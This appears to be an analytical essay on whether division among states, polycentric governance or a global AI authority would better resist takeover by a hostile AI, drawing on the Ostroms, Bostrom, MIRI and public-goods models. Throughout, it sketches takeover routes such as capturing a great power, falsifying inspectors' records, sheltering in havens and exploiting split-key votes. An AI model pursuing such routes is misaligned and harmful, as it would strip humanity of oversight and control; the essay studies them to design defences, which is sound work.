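Most of the world's two hundred states wouldn't be serious obstacles to an AI that had already captured a great power. The United States and Russia own nearly nine in ten of the world's nuclear warheads, and most AI chips are in the United States and China. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) reports clear leaders among nations in AI investment, performance and adoption, and describes American dominance as the goal of policy. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. An AI that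 captured the United States might not need to capture Kenya or Portugal if it could wait until they had fallen too far behind to matter.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains how one country could become dominant without a war. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if advanced AI made growth speed up over time, the leader could pull further and further ahead.

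A toy model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the leader starts twice as big as the rest of the world combined, growing at 10% a year while the rest grows at 5%. After 9.9 years, the leader is 100 times its original size and the rest has about doubled, so the leader's share of world output has risen from 67% to 99%. No real economy could follow this formula for long, since the leader's output would become infinite after ten years.

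Forethought concludes that a leading country could pass 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to. A hostile AI in charge of that country presumably would try. In its work on coups, Forethought also warns that seizing the country at the frontier of AI might eventually let the plotters control the rest of the world.

Defenders of division can reply that this would take time and that other states would see it happening. The argument about growth deliberately leaves out military intervention. Rivals could threaten the leader's data centres, stop selling it materials or copy its technology. Researchers at RAND contrast two views of an early lead in artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears. On the other, the leader entrenches itself permanently. They note that people often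 argue about this from competing intuitions. If the first view is right, an AI that captured the leading country would gain only a temporary advantage, although that might be enough if it acted quickly.

A state can also be dangerous to attack even if it is much weaker than its attacker. France's economy is about a tenth the size of America's, and it has around 290 nuclear warheads to America's several thousand, yet no American president could attack it without putting American cities at risk. Again, though, a hostile AI might accept such a risk.

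The division between the United States and China probably protects humanity more than any other, because each has a large army, builds its own leading AI models, and has a strong reason to investigate if the other starts behaving strangely. An AI that captured one would not control the other. But this gives the AI only two serious obstacles, plus perhaps a handful of smaller nuclear powers, rather than one for each of the world's roughly two hundred countries. A flaw in software or chips that both countries use could also let the AI get past both.

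## What research on overlapping governments says about resilience

Arguments for political fragmentation that rely on examples from organisms and markets need better evidence. Some comes from political scientists, who have studied overlapping governments since the 1960s. In what they call polycentric governance, many decision centres have overlapping duties and take account of one another, and none is in charge of all the others. Most of the cases are suburbs, fisheries and irrigation canals, which are very different from armies and data centres.

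The theory began as a defence of metropolitan areas with many local governments. American reformers wanted to merge each area's towns, counties and special districts into one big government, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called "Gargantua". In an essay reprinted in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), they replied that the small governments might already work as a system if they competed, made contracts and had some way to settle disputes. Lakewood, near Los Angeles, became a city in 1954 and bought services from the county. The county sold police protection in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, and cities could also run services themselves. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought people had to find out case by case whether many governments do better than one.

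### Why overlap might help

In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for having several bodies do the same job. His example was an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the plane. According to a project-management article, *Redundancy is good say what*, if each body fails with probability Q and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n bodies succeeds is 1 − Q^n. Three bodies that each fail one time in ten would then all fail only one time in a thousand.

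Suppose that in two crises out of a hundred, something disables all the bodies at once, such as a false report that everyone believes. The chance of total failure is then at least 2%, even with fifty bodies. According to NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, no amount of redundancy can push the risk of failure below the chance of such a shared cause. The formula also assumes that one success is enough, as it is when landing a plane, but deleting every copy of a hostile AI requires each state to succeed on its own territory.

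Unlike a backup rudder, an agency may do less if it expects another to act, and its staff may not want the job done. Earlier research had treated agencies' behaviour as fixed, so Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled agencies that choose how hard to work and may disagree with whoever set the task.

Another of Landau's points matters more for capture. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes him as writing that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" couldn't detect error. If a hostile AI altered the records of the only agency that counts a country's AI chips, officials would have nothing to check them against. A second agency's separate records would show a different total, and somebody might ask why.

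Separate governments can also try different policies and copy what works, as countries could during COVID-19. They may know more about local conditions. Vincent Ostrom argued in *Polycentricity* (1972) that central decision-makers become overloaded and that subordinates slant their reports to please them.

The idea of mutual monitoring comes mainly from Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on how people govern shared resources. One of her cases was a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had quarrelled over the best spots. They began drawing lots each September to assign fishing sites, and each boat then moved to the next site every day. If someone took the wrong site, the fisher assigned to it that day would turn up and object. Satellites can similarly let governments monitor large data centres, but not a few rented servers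 in another country.

### What the studies measured

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the theory on police departments in the 1970s, when many reformers were sure that bigger departments were better. In Indianapolis they compared three small communities that ran their own police with three similar neighbourhoods next to them, patrolled by the city's much larger department. Residents of the small communities were less likely to report being victims of crime, and they rated their police higher. In the Chicago area the researchers compared two poor Black suburbs with similar neighbourhoods inside the city. The suburbs had only a few officers on duty and the city was spending about fourteen times as much, but suburban residents received roughly the same service or better.

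A later survey of 80 metropolitan areas found little duplication. Areas with many separate patrol forces tended to get a larger share of their officers onto the street, but areas did better when only a few bodies provided crime laboratories and radio dispatch.

Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, calls this research strong support for the theory's claims about efficiency and responsiveness. It is much weaker support for resilience, because the researchers compared ordinary services in ordinary years and did not observe how well a suburb coped when the county's police radio failed or a neighbouring department collapsed. The comparisons also often relied on asking residents, and people who choose to live in a small independent suburb may differ from their neighbours in ways that careful matching misses.

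Research on shared resources provides more evidence about endurance. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom described arrangements for managing mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. All had lasted more than a hundred years, and the oldest more than a thousand. She chose them because they had lasted, so their ages don't show how many similar arrangements collapsed. She also studied failures, including some Turkish fisheries.

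Researchers working with Elinor Ostrom gathered information on 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by a government agency. About one in seven of the farmer-run systems was in poor condition, compared with nearly half of the agency-run ones. The agency systems tended to be larger, which may explain part of the gap.

Local institutions can survive a takeover without preventing it. When James I of Aragon conquered Valencia in 1238, he let farmers go on sharing irrigation water by the customs they had followed under Muslim rule, because those customs were useful to him. An AI that had taken over might likewise leave many local institutions running.

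More recent research is mixed. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, found 179 empirical articles published between 2006 and 2020 and examined 112 of them closely. Several found that polycentric systems coped better with outside shocks, but usually only when the decision centres could coordinate and exchange information effectively. At least a dozen associated polycentric governance with higher costs of reaching and carrying out agreements. Only 33 stated explicit hypotheses, and most studies in the wider sample covered two years or less, which is a short period for judging resilience.

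Baldwin and her co-authors tried to explain why polycentric governance works in some places and fails in others, and concluded that there wasn't yet enough research to answer the question. One failure they cite is South Africa's handling of infectious disease, which Evan Lieberman studied. Disease is probably a closer comparison for a hostile AI than a canal, because infections cross boundaries and grow while officials argue about who is responsible.

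### Whether states meet the conditions

In his 1972 paper, Vincent Ostrom listed three conditions for a polycentric system to perform efficiently. Each government must match the scale of the problem it handles, governments must cooperate where they would all gain, and they must have some way to settle their conflicts. He also admitted that the 1961 essay had seriously neglected the shared rules that hold such a system together.

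*Polycentric Systems of Governance* (Carlisle and Gruby, 2019) presents a model of how systems with many decision centres govern natural resources. Its conditions for adapting well include diverse institutions, links that let decision centres learn from one another, accountability, and ways to resolve conflict. An earlier version in Carlisle's dissertation also requires rules that apply throughout the system. The dissertation doesn't claim that the model suits other settings, and its case study of a fishery in Palau found that the system there didn't fully achieve the expected benefits.

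Shared rules are the condition that states most clearly lack, at least in the form the cities had. Lakewood and Los Angeles County both answered to California's courts, and neither could invade the other. Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), describes her early research on Californian water producers, who were pumping so much groundwater that seawater was seeping in near the coast. They negotiated limits, and a court made them binding. States have treaties and mostly keep them, but the International Court of Justice can't judge a dispute unless the states involved accept its jurisdiction. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

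States meet the condition of adjusting to one another, since governments watch each other constantly. But Ostrom and his co-authors counted competition and conflict among the ways that decision centres take account of one another, so two countries in an arms race would also meet it. The studies of resilience found that coordination was useful, and rivals coordinate much less.

The condition about scale may count against the usual case for division. The 1961 essay gives the example of smog in Pasadena, which the city could not have solved alone because the polluted air covered a far larger area. Counties set up pollution control districts, and when those also proved too small, California took on more of the job. A hostile AI with copies on several continents would likewise be too widespread for any one country to handle. By the theory's own standard, some parts of the defence, such as tracing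 the copies and ordering their deletion, should probably be handled above the national level. Armies and power grids could stay separate, since the theory lets each job have its own scale.

In 2010 Elinor Ostrom applied the theory to climate change, a worldwide problem. She argued that cities, firms and national governments should start cutting emissions without waiting for one global treaty, because they could learn from each other and build trust. She also warned of "leakage", the movement of polluting activity to places with looser rules. This is close to the haven argument, but leakage does less damage to climate policy than a haven would do to containing a hostile AI. If a factory cuts its emissions and half of them move abroad, the other half still stay out of the atmosphere, whereas a hostile AI with one haven left can copy itself back into other countries.

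Vincent Ostrom himself was cautious about extending the theory this far. He accepted that nation-states could be units of analysis, but wrote that markets, elections and international relations might involve such different calculations that predictions about one wouldn't hold for another.

His argument about constitutions seems to transfer better. If one body makes the law, enforces it and can change it, nobody can enforce the law against that body. The American answer was to divide power among several bodies that can each block the others. Divided power would matter a great deal if a hostile AI captured a government, and its absence is a serious worry about proposals for a single global body. But any body that can veto a captured president can also veto an emergency shutdown, and Baldwin and her colleagues list too many veto points as a known weakness of polycentric systems.

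### An opponent that adapts

Fish stocks and smog don't plan against the governments that manage them, as a hostile AI could. A fishing village that finds a good rule can usually keep using it for years, and neighbouring villages have time to notice. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, took roughly a decade of trial and error to get their system right. A hostile AI might give governments only weeks, and it could read their published findings as easily as their allies could.

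Police departments face opponents who adapt, since a burglar can choose the suburb with fewer patrols. This makes the police research slightly more relevant to a hostile AI than the other research on overlapping governments. But the studies mainly compared the service that residents received, so they provide little evidence about whether criminals exploited the boundaries between departments. A hostile AI might also seek political power in several jurisdictions at once, which a burglar can't do.

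The rule-breakers in the commons cases were mostly neighbours. A fisher caught in the wrong spot still wanted to fish those waters next year and stay on speaking terms with the others, so a small penalty could work. A hostile AI would have no such reason to keep the peace, and it might pose as one of the neighbours. Mutual monitoring would then need a way to verify who was reporting what, which a fishing village doesn't need because everyone knows everyone.

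Of these mechanisms, local knowledge would probably hold up best against a hostile AI. An engineer who has run the same power station for twenty years may notice a strange instruction that a distant ministry would approve. This helps only if the engineer can refuse the instruction, and it does not require the world to be divided into two hundred sovereign states.

### Applying the theory to AI

Papers published in 2026 have begun to apply these ideas to AI, mostly by argument. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They propose a federal, polycentric arrangement in which the four check one another, modelled on the separation of powers. They describe their arguments as largely conceptual and rely on the institutions of liberal democracies with market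 economies, which leaves out China, where much of the world's frontier AI comes from. The paper draws an analogy from constitutional design to AI, and applying it to relations between states would take a further step.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, offers more reason for doubt. He asks whether a superintelligent AI given limited authority would meet six requirements of good government, such as accountability and the ability of people to correct it, and finds structural failures in four. He argues that checks which work independently on human institutions would start to fail together, because each depends on people being able to understand and oversee the system. The same might be true of separate governments. Fifty parliaments would offer little redundancy if all of them had to judge the same AI's behaviour and none could follow its reasoning. This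 too is theory, and Rost is writing about an AI that people have put in office, not one that is trying to seize power.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines coordination, the condition that the resilience studies found most important. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and barely cover how companies, governments and cloud providers would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha cites experiments from climate research in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much money is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Governments facing a hostile AI would be in much the same position, since nobody would know how many data centres had to close to beat it. The experiments are evidence of this problem, but they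 used a game about climate change, and the players didn't face an opponent trying to mislead them.

Mengesha's remedy is a registry where companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in advance for how they would respond to given scenarios and what would trigger each response. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. States could adopt something similar without giving up any sovereignty, and it would provide some of the coordination that the cities the Ostroms studied had and that states mostly lack. However, the registry would be very useful to a hostile AI that stole it.

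## One global authority as a safeguard and as a target

The Californian cities that the Ostroms studied had a state government above them, but sovereign states have no comparable authority above them. A global authority with power to control advanced AI everywhere would fill that gap. It could order a shutdown in a country that would otherwise become a haven for a hostile AI. Because its power would extend to every country, a hostile AI would gain more from capturing it than from capturing any single government.

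### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for stronger world governance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

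Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

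The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States can't watch their people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes. States also have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary, with many acting out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

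The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and even if he had, someone else would have found the trick. Governments could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but not everywhere and not in time. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, today's population would include about 8,000 of them, far more than the number of large cities.

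Bostrom argues that people in such a world would be protected only if every state had policing good enough to intercept nearly every attempt. Other black balls would tempt governments themselves, such as a technology that let whichever side struck first win a nuclear war almost unharmed. Domestic policing wouldn't help in that case, but an effective global authority could forbid all states to use the technology and send inspectors. In a version of the haven argument that concerns human attackers, he compares a state that refused the necessary safeguards, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

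He also doubts that the world could wait until the danger was obvious. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiating an agreement or building a surveillance system takes years, while a warning might come only days or hours ahead.

The argument for a global authority fits a hostile AI less well than it fits "easy nukes", Bostrom's hypothetical nuclear weapons made from materials such as glass and batteries. Unlike those weapons, an AI might try to take over the police. The "High-tech Panopticon" that Bostrom imagines would also depend on AI. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and human officers would review what it flagged. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output to cover everyone. A hostile AI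 that got into it could watch nearly everyone, including the people trying to organise against it.

Bostrom admits that surveillance and world government have serious costs. Better surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would reduce useful competition between states and create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A world government would also be remote from the people it governed and might drift away from their interests. He describes surveillance held on standby as a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". He says his argument gives one reason for such powers but doesn't settle whether they are a good idea overall. Critics who treat the Panopticon as his recommendation miss this, although he does say in his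 summary that a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction would need real-time worldwide surveillance.

### What the proposed bodies could do

The main proposals for AI would create a new international body, not a world government. They differ mostly in whether that body would build AI, stop others from building it, or only coordinate.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strongest form of an authority that builds AI itself. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still make narrow models for limited purposes. According to *Taking control* (2023), MAGIC's researchers would have security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and a worldwide cap on computing power would mean they did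 not have to race. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether states would agree to the moratorium and what rules would enforce it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to stop frontier development rather than move it. It regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligent AI soon. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four futures and give each a rough rating for four dangers:

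| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International "off switch", then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI work on demand. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and people less worried about extinction would probably change several of them. But even advocates of a halt don't claim it would lower the risk of a lasting bad regime below today's level.

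MIRI has since drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, ban research leading towards superintelligence, and check compliance, since its members wouldn't trust each other. Safe existing AI applications could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

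The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a much more modest body, a United Nations platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and many contributors come from Chinese companies and institutes. The platform would coordinate, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and treaties would gradually add obligations for members. Its models include the body that sets standards for civil aviation and the system in which countries review one another's nuclear safety. Because the platform would respect sovereign equality, a government that sheltered a hostile AI would face little from it beyond criticism.

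A fourth design tries to combine central control with independent checks. An international organisation would gather most of the chips used for frontier AI into a few monitored sites, where it would develop AI and supervise its use. Member states would hold remote off switches that a large minority of them, perhaps 30%, could use together, even against the organisation's wishes. The sites would be far from cities so that any state with the means could bomb them as a last resort. Supporters cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent. It put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common High Authority in 1952, seven years after some of them had been at war with each other.

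### The fear of a world without outsiders

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, treats a permanent world dictatorship as a catastrophe in its own right. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand years or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008) and warned that people who want world government as a defence against other catastrophes could be preparing the way for this greater one.

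History offers some reassurance, because the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long, as Caplan noted on Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. But these regimes existed in a divided world. A world government would face no foreign armies, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

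The law professor Ilya Somin argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that people also couldn't "vote with their feet", because there would be nowhere to go. He guessed on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than 50%, but he thought even a small risk should worry people because the result would be so terrible. Somin's figure is for a world where a world government already exists and Caplan's isn't, so the two aren't directly comparable. Neither comes from a formal model.

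Other critics of Bostrom question whether a global authority would use its power for the intended purpose. Most governments could already tax carbon or end wasteful farm subsidies, but many don't, because the people who benefit from the current policy are better organised than the people it harms. A global authority would face similar lobbies, with more money at stake. It would also have to stay in power to prevent anything, which would give it reasons to suppress dissent, block harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals, and seek out dangerous weapons for itself.

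These objections are strongest against a state that watches everybody. An inspectorate that counts chips and visits data centres would have much less power over ordinary life, and it could leave elections, courts and newspapers alone. But a hostile AI could exploit the inspectorate without turning it into a tyranny. It might keep the staff and committees in place and alter the inspectors' findings, and governments without separate records to check against might never notice.

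### What an attacker would gain

How much an attacker would gain depends on whether the authority controls only AI development or also armies and infrastructure. It depends almost as much on whether the authority builds AI itself.

| Body captured | What the hostile AI gets | What stays outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects and halts AI work | Locations and weaknesses of data centres, false reports, some power to close rivals' sites | Armies, power grids, most chips |
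| Builds all advanced AI | The best models, most of the chips, the leading researchers | Armies and power grids |
| Governs armies and infrastructure too | Command of nearly everything | Officials and soldiers who refuse orders |

A hostile AI that captured an inspectorate could certify its own hiding place as empty. More dangerously, it could falsely accuse a laboratory of breaking the rules, and governments might then shut down the AI systems they needed for their defence. It would still have to persuade governments to act, because the inspectorate would have no soldiers of its own. If the treaty had worked until then, the AI would also have fewer highly capable systems to use.

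An authority that built all advanced AI would be a much more valuable target. A hostile AI in a poorly equipped haven would be heavily outnumbered by the copies its developer could run. But if it captured an authority that held 90% of the world's AI chips, it would have nine times as many chips as everyone else, and no outside laboratory would have a comparable system to help the defenders. Most of the world's AI computing power is already in the United States, but rival companies with separate staff and security own most of it, so an attacker couldn't get it all with one break-in.

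A hostile AI that captured a world government with authority over every army and power grid would have nearly taken over. People inside the government could still disobey, as soldiers sometimes do in coups, but no independent state could come to their aid. If the global authority controlled only AI, the country hosting a captured data centre could still cut off its electricity. That would work only if someone noticed the capture and the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere.

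A narrow global authority looks much safer than a broad one, and it is enough for Bostrom's argument. He says that global governance need only be able to settle the most dangerous conflicts between states, not make them cooperate on other matters. But an authority without soldiers would struggle to enforce its decisions. If a nuclear-armed state refused to close a data centre, the authority could only ask its members to act, and they might well decline. Bostrom mentions that a global body could keep its own nuclear weapons to deter states from breaking out of a disarmament agreement. Those weapons would give it more power over a defiant state, but whoever captured the authority would gain that power too.

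An authority that governs only AI might also have to become more intrusive over time. Suppose it inspects every site with at least 10,000 advanced chips, and better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to train a given system by two-thirds each year. To keep catching the same systems, it would have to lower its limit to about 1,100 chips after two years and about 120 after four. A site with 120 chips could be a single room, and inspectors would be visiting universities, hospitals and small companies.

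### Split keys, several inspectorates and vetoes

A global authority could reduce the danger of capture by ensuring that no single person or office can use its powers alone. Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system that operates only with the permission of several independent parties, though he leaves open how likely this is to work.

Suppose five officials in different countries each hold a key, and a hostile AI has an independent 10% chance of controlling each official. The more keys an order requires, the harder it is for the AI to issue a false order, but the easier it is for the AI to block a genuine one.

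| Keys needed | Chance the AI can issue a false order | Chance the AI can block a genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys does well on both counts, but only because the example assumes the keys fail independently. If all five officials kept their keys on the same kind of device, one flaw could expose all five keys.

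The number of keys required could also depend on how much harm an order can do. Training a more powerful model could need all five, and pausing the authority's own machines only two. This is the reasoning behind giving a minority of states an off switch, and it works well when stopping is the safe choice. But a pause could help the attacker if the authority's AI systems were busy tracing the attacker's copies. If about two hundred states had one vote each and 30% could order a pause, sixty votes would be enough. The sixty least populous states have less than 1% of the world's people, and an AI might find many of their governments easier to bribe or infiltrate than one great power. Weighting votes by population or computing power would fix that, but it would let a few large states block a pause.

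Shared control also takes time. If an order needs three of the five keys and each official takes a day to check the evidence, the order takes three days when they work one after another. If they work at the same time, it still has to wait for the third to finish. The authority could act faster by letting any official order a halt that expires after two days unless two others confirm it. This would cause more false alarms, and an AI that controlled one official could use repeated alarms to make the others stop paying attention.

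Using several inspectorates is a more direct safeguard against false reports. Argentina and Brazil have run a joint agency since 1991 that inspects nuclear plants in both countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them as well. An AI that wanted to hide material there would have to fool both. For data centres, a second inspectorate might use different instruments and staff, and perhaps answer to a rival government. But more people would know each site's weak points, and somebody would have to decide what to do when the reports disagreed. By early 2003, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the United States invaded anyway, relying on intelligence that proved wrong.

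Vetoes are the oldest of these safeguards. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority. The authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous activities, and no state could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the new body. But vetoes can also block enforcement. In November 2017 Russia vetoed renewing the mandate of the team identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, which ended the team's work.

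The effect of a national veto depends on what it covers. If each government can refuse an inspection or a shutdown on its own territory, any state can still become a haven for a hostile AI. A veto over new powers for the authority is much less harmful. Members could agree in advance that inspectors may enter any large data centre, while requiring every member's consent before the authority could acquire weapons, run power grids or build its own AI. In an emergency, the authority would have to wait for that consent only if it needed a power it lacked.

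### A narrow authority above independent states

These safeguards suggest a hybrid in which a global authority would track advanced chips, inspect large sites and order dangerous systems to shut down, while states kept their own armies, police and power grids. This division matches Vincent Ostrom's condition that each government should fit the scale of its problem.

A hybrid would probably reduce havens caused by ignorance or lack of resources, because the authority could find copies of the AI that a poor government had missed and help delete them. It would do less about a government that knowingly sheltered an AI. Other states would still have to cut off that government's trade or use force, but they would at least have an agreed finding to act on.

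If states keep the power to shut down a global authority, a hostile AI should have less to capture, provided that the authority doesn't build the best AI itself. If it does, the states may gradually lose the ability to check it. A government that had closed its own laboratories ten years earlier might still have the off switch but no experts who could tell whether the authority's systems were behaving strangely. Its ministers would then have to rely on the authority's own advice about whether to shut it down.

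National teams could preserve that expertise, but they would need advanced systems to practise on, and each team's site would be another place from which a hostile AI might escape. Letting the teams study the authority's systems at its own sites would avoid some of this risk, but they would then depend on the authority to show them the right systems. Allowing each great power one closely inspected laboratory would keep the checks more independent, but it would give up the main advantage claimed for a single project such as MAGIC, the absence of a race.

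## When one weak state is enough and when one strong defender is

A worldwide shutdown of a hostile AI can fail because one country doesn't take part, and a takeover can fail because one country holds out. Both situations are covered by the economic theory of public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the total of what people contributed, but in 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways.

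### Dikes around an island

Hirshleifer imagined Anarchia, a flat island with no government, where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the dike along its stretch of coast. If the sea comes over one dike, the whole island floods. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) explains that the lowest dike therefore sets the protection everyone gets, which is known as the weakest-link rule.

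The economist Hal Varian uses city walls to illustrate the alternatives in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). If the town builds one wall whose strength depends on everybody's work, protection follows the sum rule. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it follows the best-shot rule.

Suppose three citizens contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of work. Protection is 16 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If a fourth citizen contributes 1 unit, the sum rises to 17, the minimum falls to 1 and the maximum stays at 9.

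*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) also allows for cases between the sum and the minimum, where the smallest contribution counts most and each larger one counts less. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the original three citizens would get 6.75 units of protection. Denying havens to a hostile AI may be closer to these cases than to Anarchia, because closing the second-worst haven still helps somewhat when the worst one stays open.

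The island example also has a flaw. Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that nothing stops a nervous owner from building a dike around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbour. If two owners each hold half of a square island, separate defences take five sides' worth of dike and a shared one takes four, so cooperation saves money, but an owner can stay dry without it. Brooks makes a similar point about wartime convoys, which in theory moved at the speed of the slowest ship. In practice, they left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* was fast enough to cross most of the Atlantic without an escort.

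A country that keeps its army's command network off the internet has built an inner dike of this kind. It pays more than it would if every state closed its havens, but its safety no longer depends entirely on the most careless government. Unlike the sea, which doesn't rise when a neighbour's land floods, a hostile AI can use a haven to earn money and buy machines, so a barrier that is high enough this year may be too low next year.

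### What each state would choose to do

The three rules describe what a given set of contributions achieves. Varian's model adds the question of how much each party would choose to contribute. He had computer systems in mind, but the parties could equally be states. Party *i* receives

P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

x₁ and x₂ are the two parties' efforts, and F is their sum, minimum or maximum. P is the probability that the defence holds, and it rises with F at a decreasing rate. Party *i* values a successful defence at vᵢ, and each unit of effort lowers its payoff by cᵢ. An equilibrium is a pair of efforts that neither party would want to change alone.

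As an invented example, suppose P = 1 − e^(−F) and each unit of effort costs 1. Country A values a successful defence at 10 and country B values it at 4. If each defended itself alone, A would stop at 2.3 units of effort, for a 90% chance of success, and B at 1.4 units, for 75%.

| Rule | Who contributes in equilibrium | Chance that the defence holds | Chance if they maximised their joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
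| Sum | A alone | 90% | 93% |
| Weakest link | Both equally, up to 1.4 units | 75% at most | 86% |
| Best shot | A alone | 90% | 93% |

Under the sum rule, B free rides on A's work because anything B did would only let A do less. Under the weakest-link rule, A gains nothing by going beyond B's effort, so the country with less to gain relative to its costs sets the level for both. They could also get stuck at a lower level, even at zero, because neither gains by doing more alone. Varian thinks they would probably reach the highest of these levels, since both prefer it, and in his model they certainly would if one moved first and the other could see what it had done.

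Varian treats the best-shot rule like the sum rule, with the keener party making all the effort. With these numbers, though, there is a second equilibrium in which B makes all the effort. A then gets 75% protection for free, which is worth 7.5 to A, whereas paying for the full 2.3 units itself would leave A with only 6.7. So the world might end up with a mediocre defence against a hostile AI because the state that could build the best one would rather let another state pay.

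Adding states doesn't always weaken a weakest-link defence. If every country valued success at 10 and paid 1 per unit of effort, they would all choose the same effort, and the defence would have a 90% chance of holding with two countries or two hundred. If a country with few trained engineers then joined and paid 4 per unit, it would make only enough effort for a 60% chance. The others would gain nothing by doing more, so the whole group would drop to 60%. Ten further countries with costs between 1 and 4 would change nothing. A bigger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs, so Varian finds that reliability falls as the group grows when costs vary, but not when the parties are identical.

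Subsidizing the newcomer may therefore be a cheaper remedy than a common government. If the other countries paid three-quarters of its costs, its own cost would fall to 1 and the group would return to 90%. Such help works only for states that want to stop a hostile AI but can't.

Varian also models an attacker. The chance that the defence holds depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost per unit of effort to the value it places on winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make his maximum effort and the attacker does just enough to keep him at that level.

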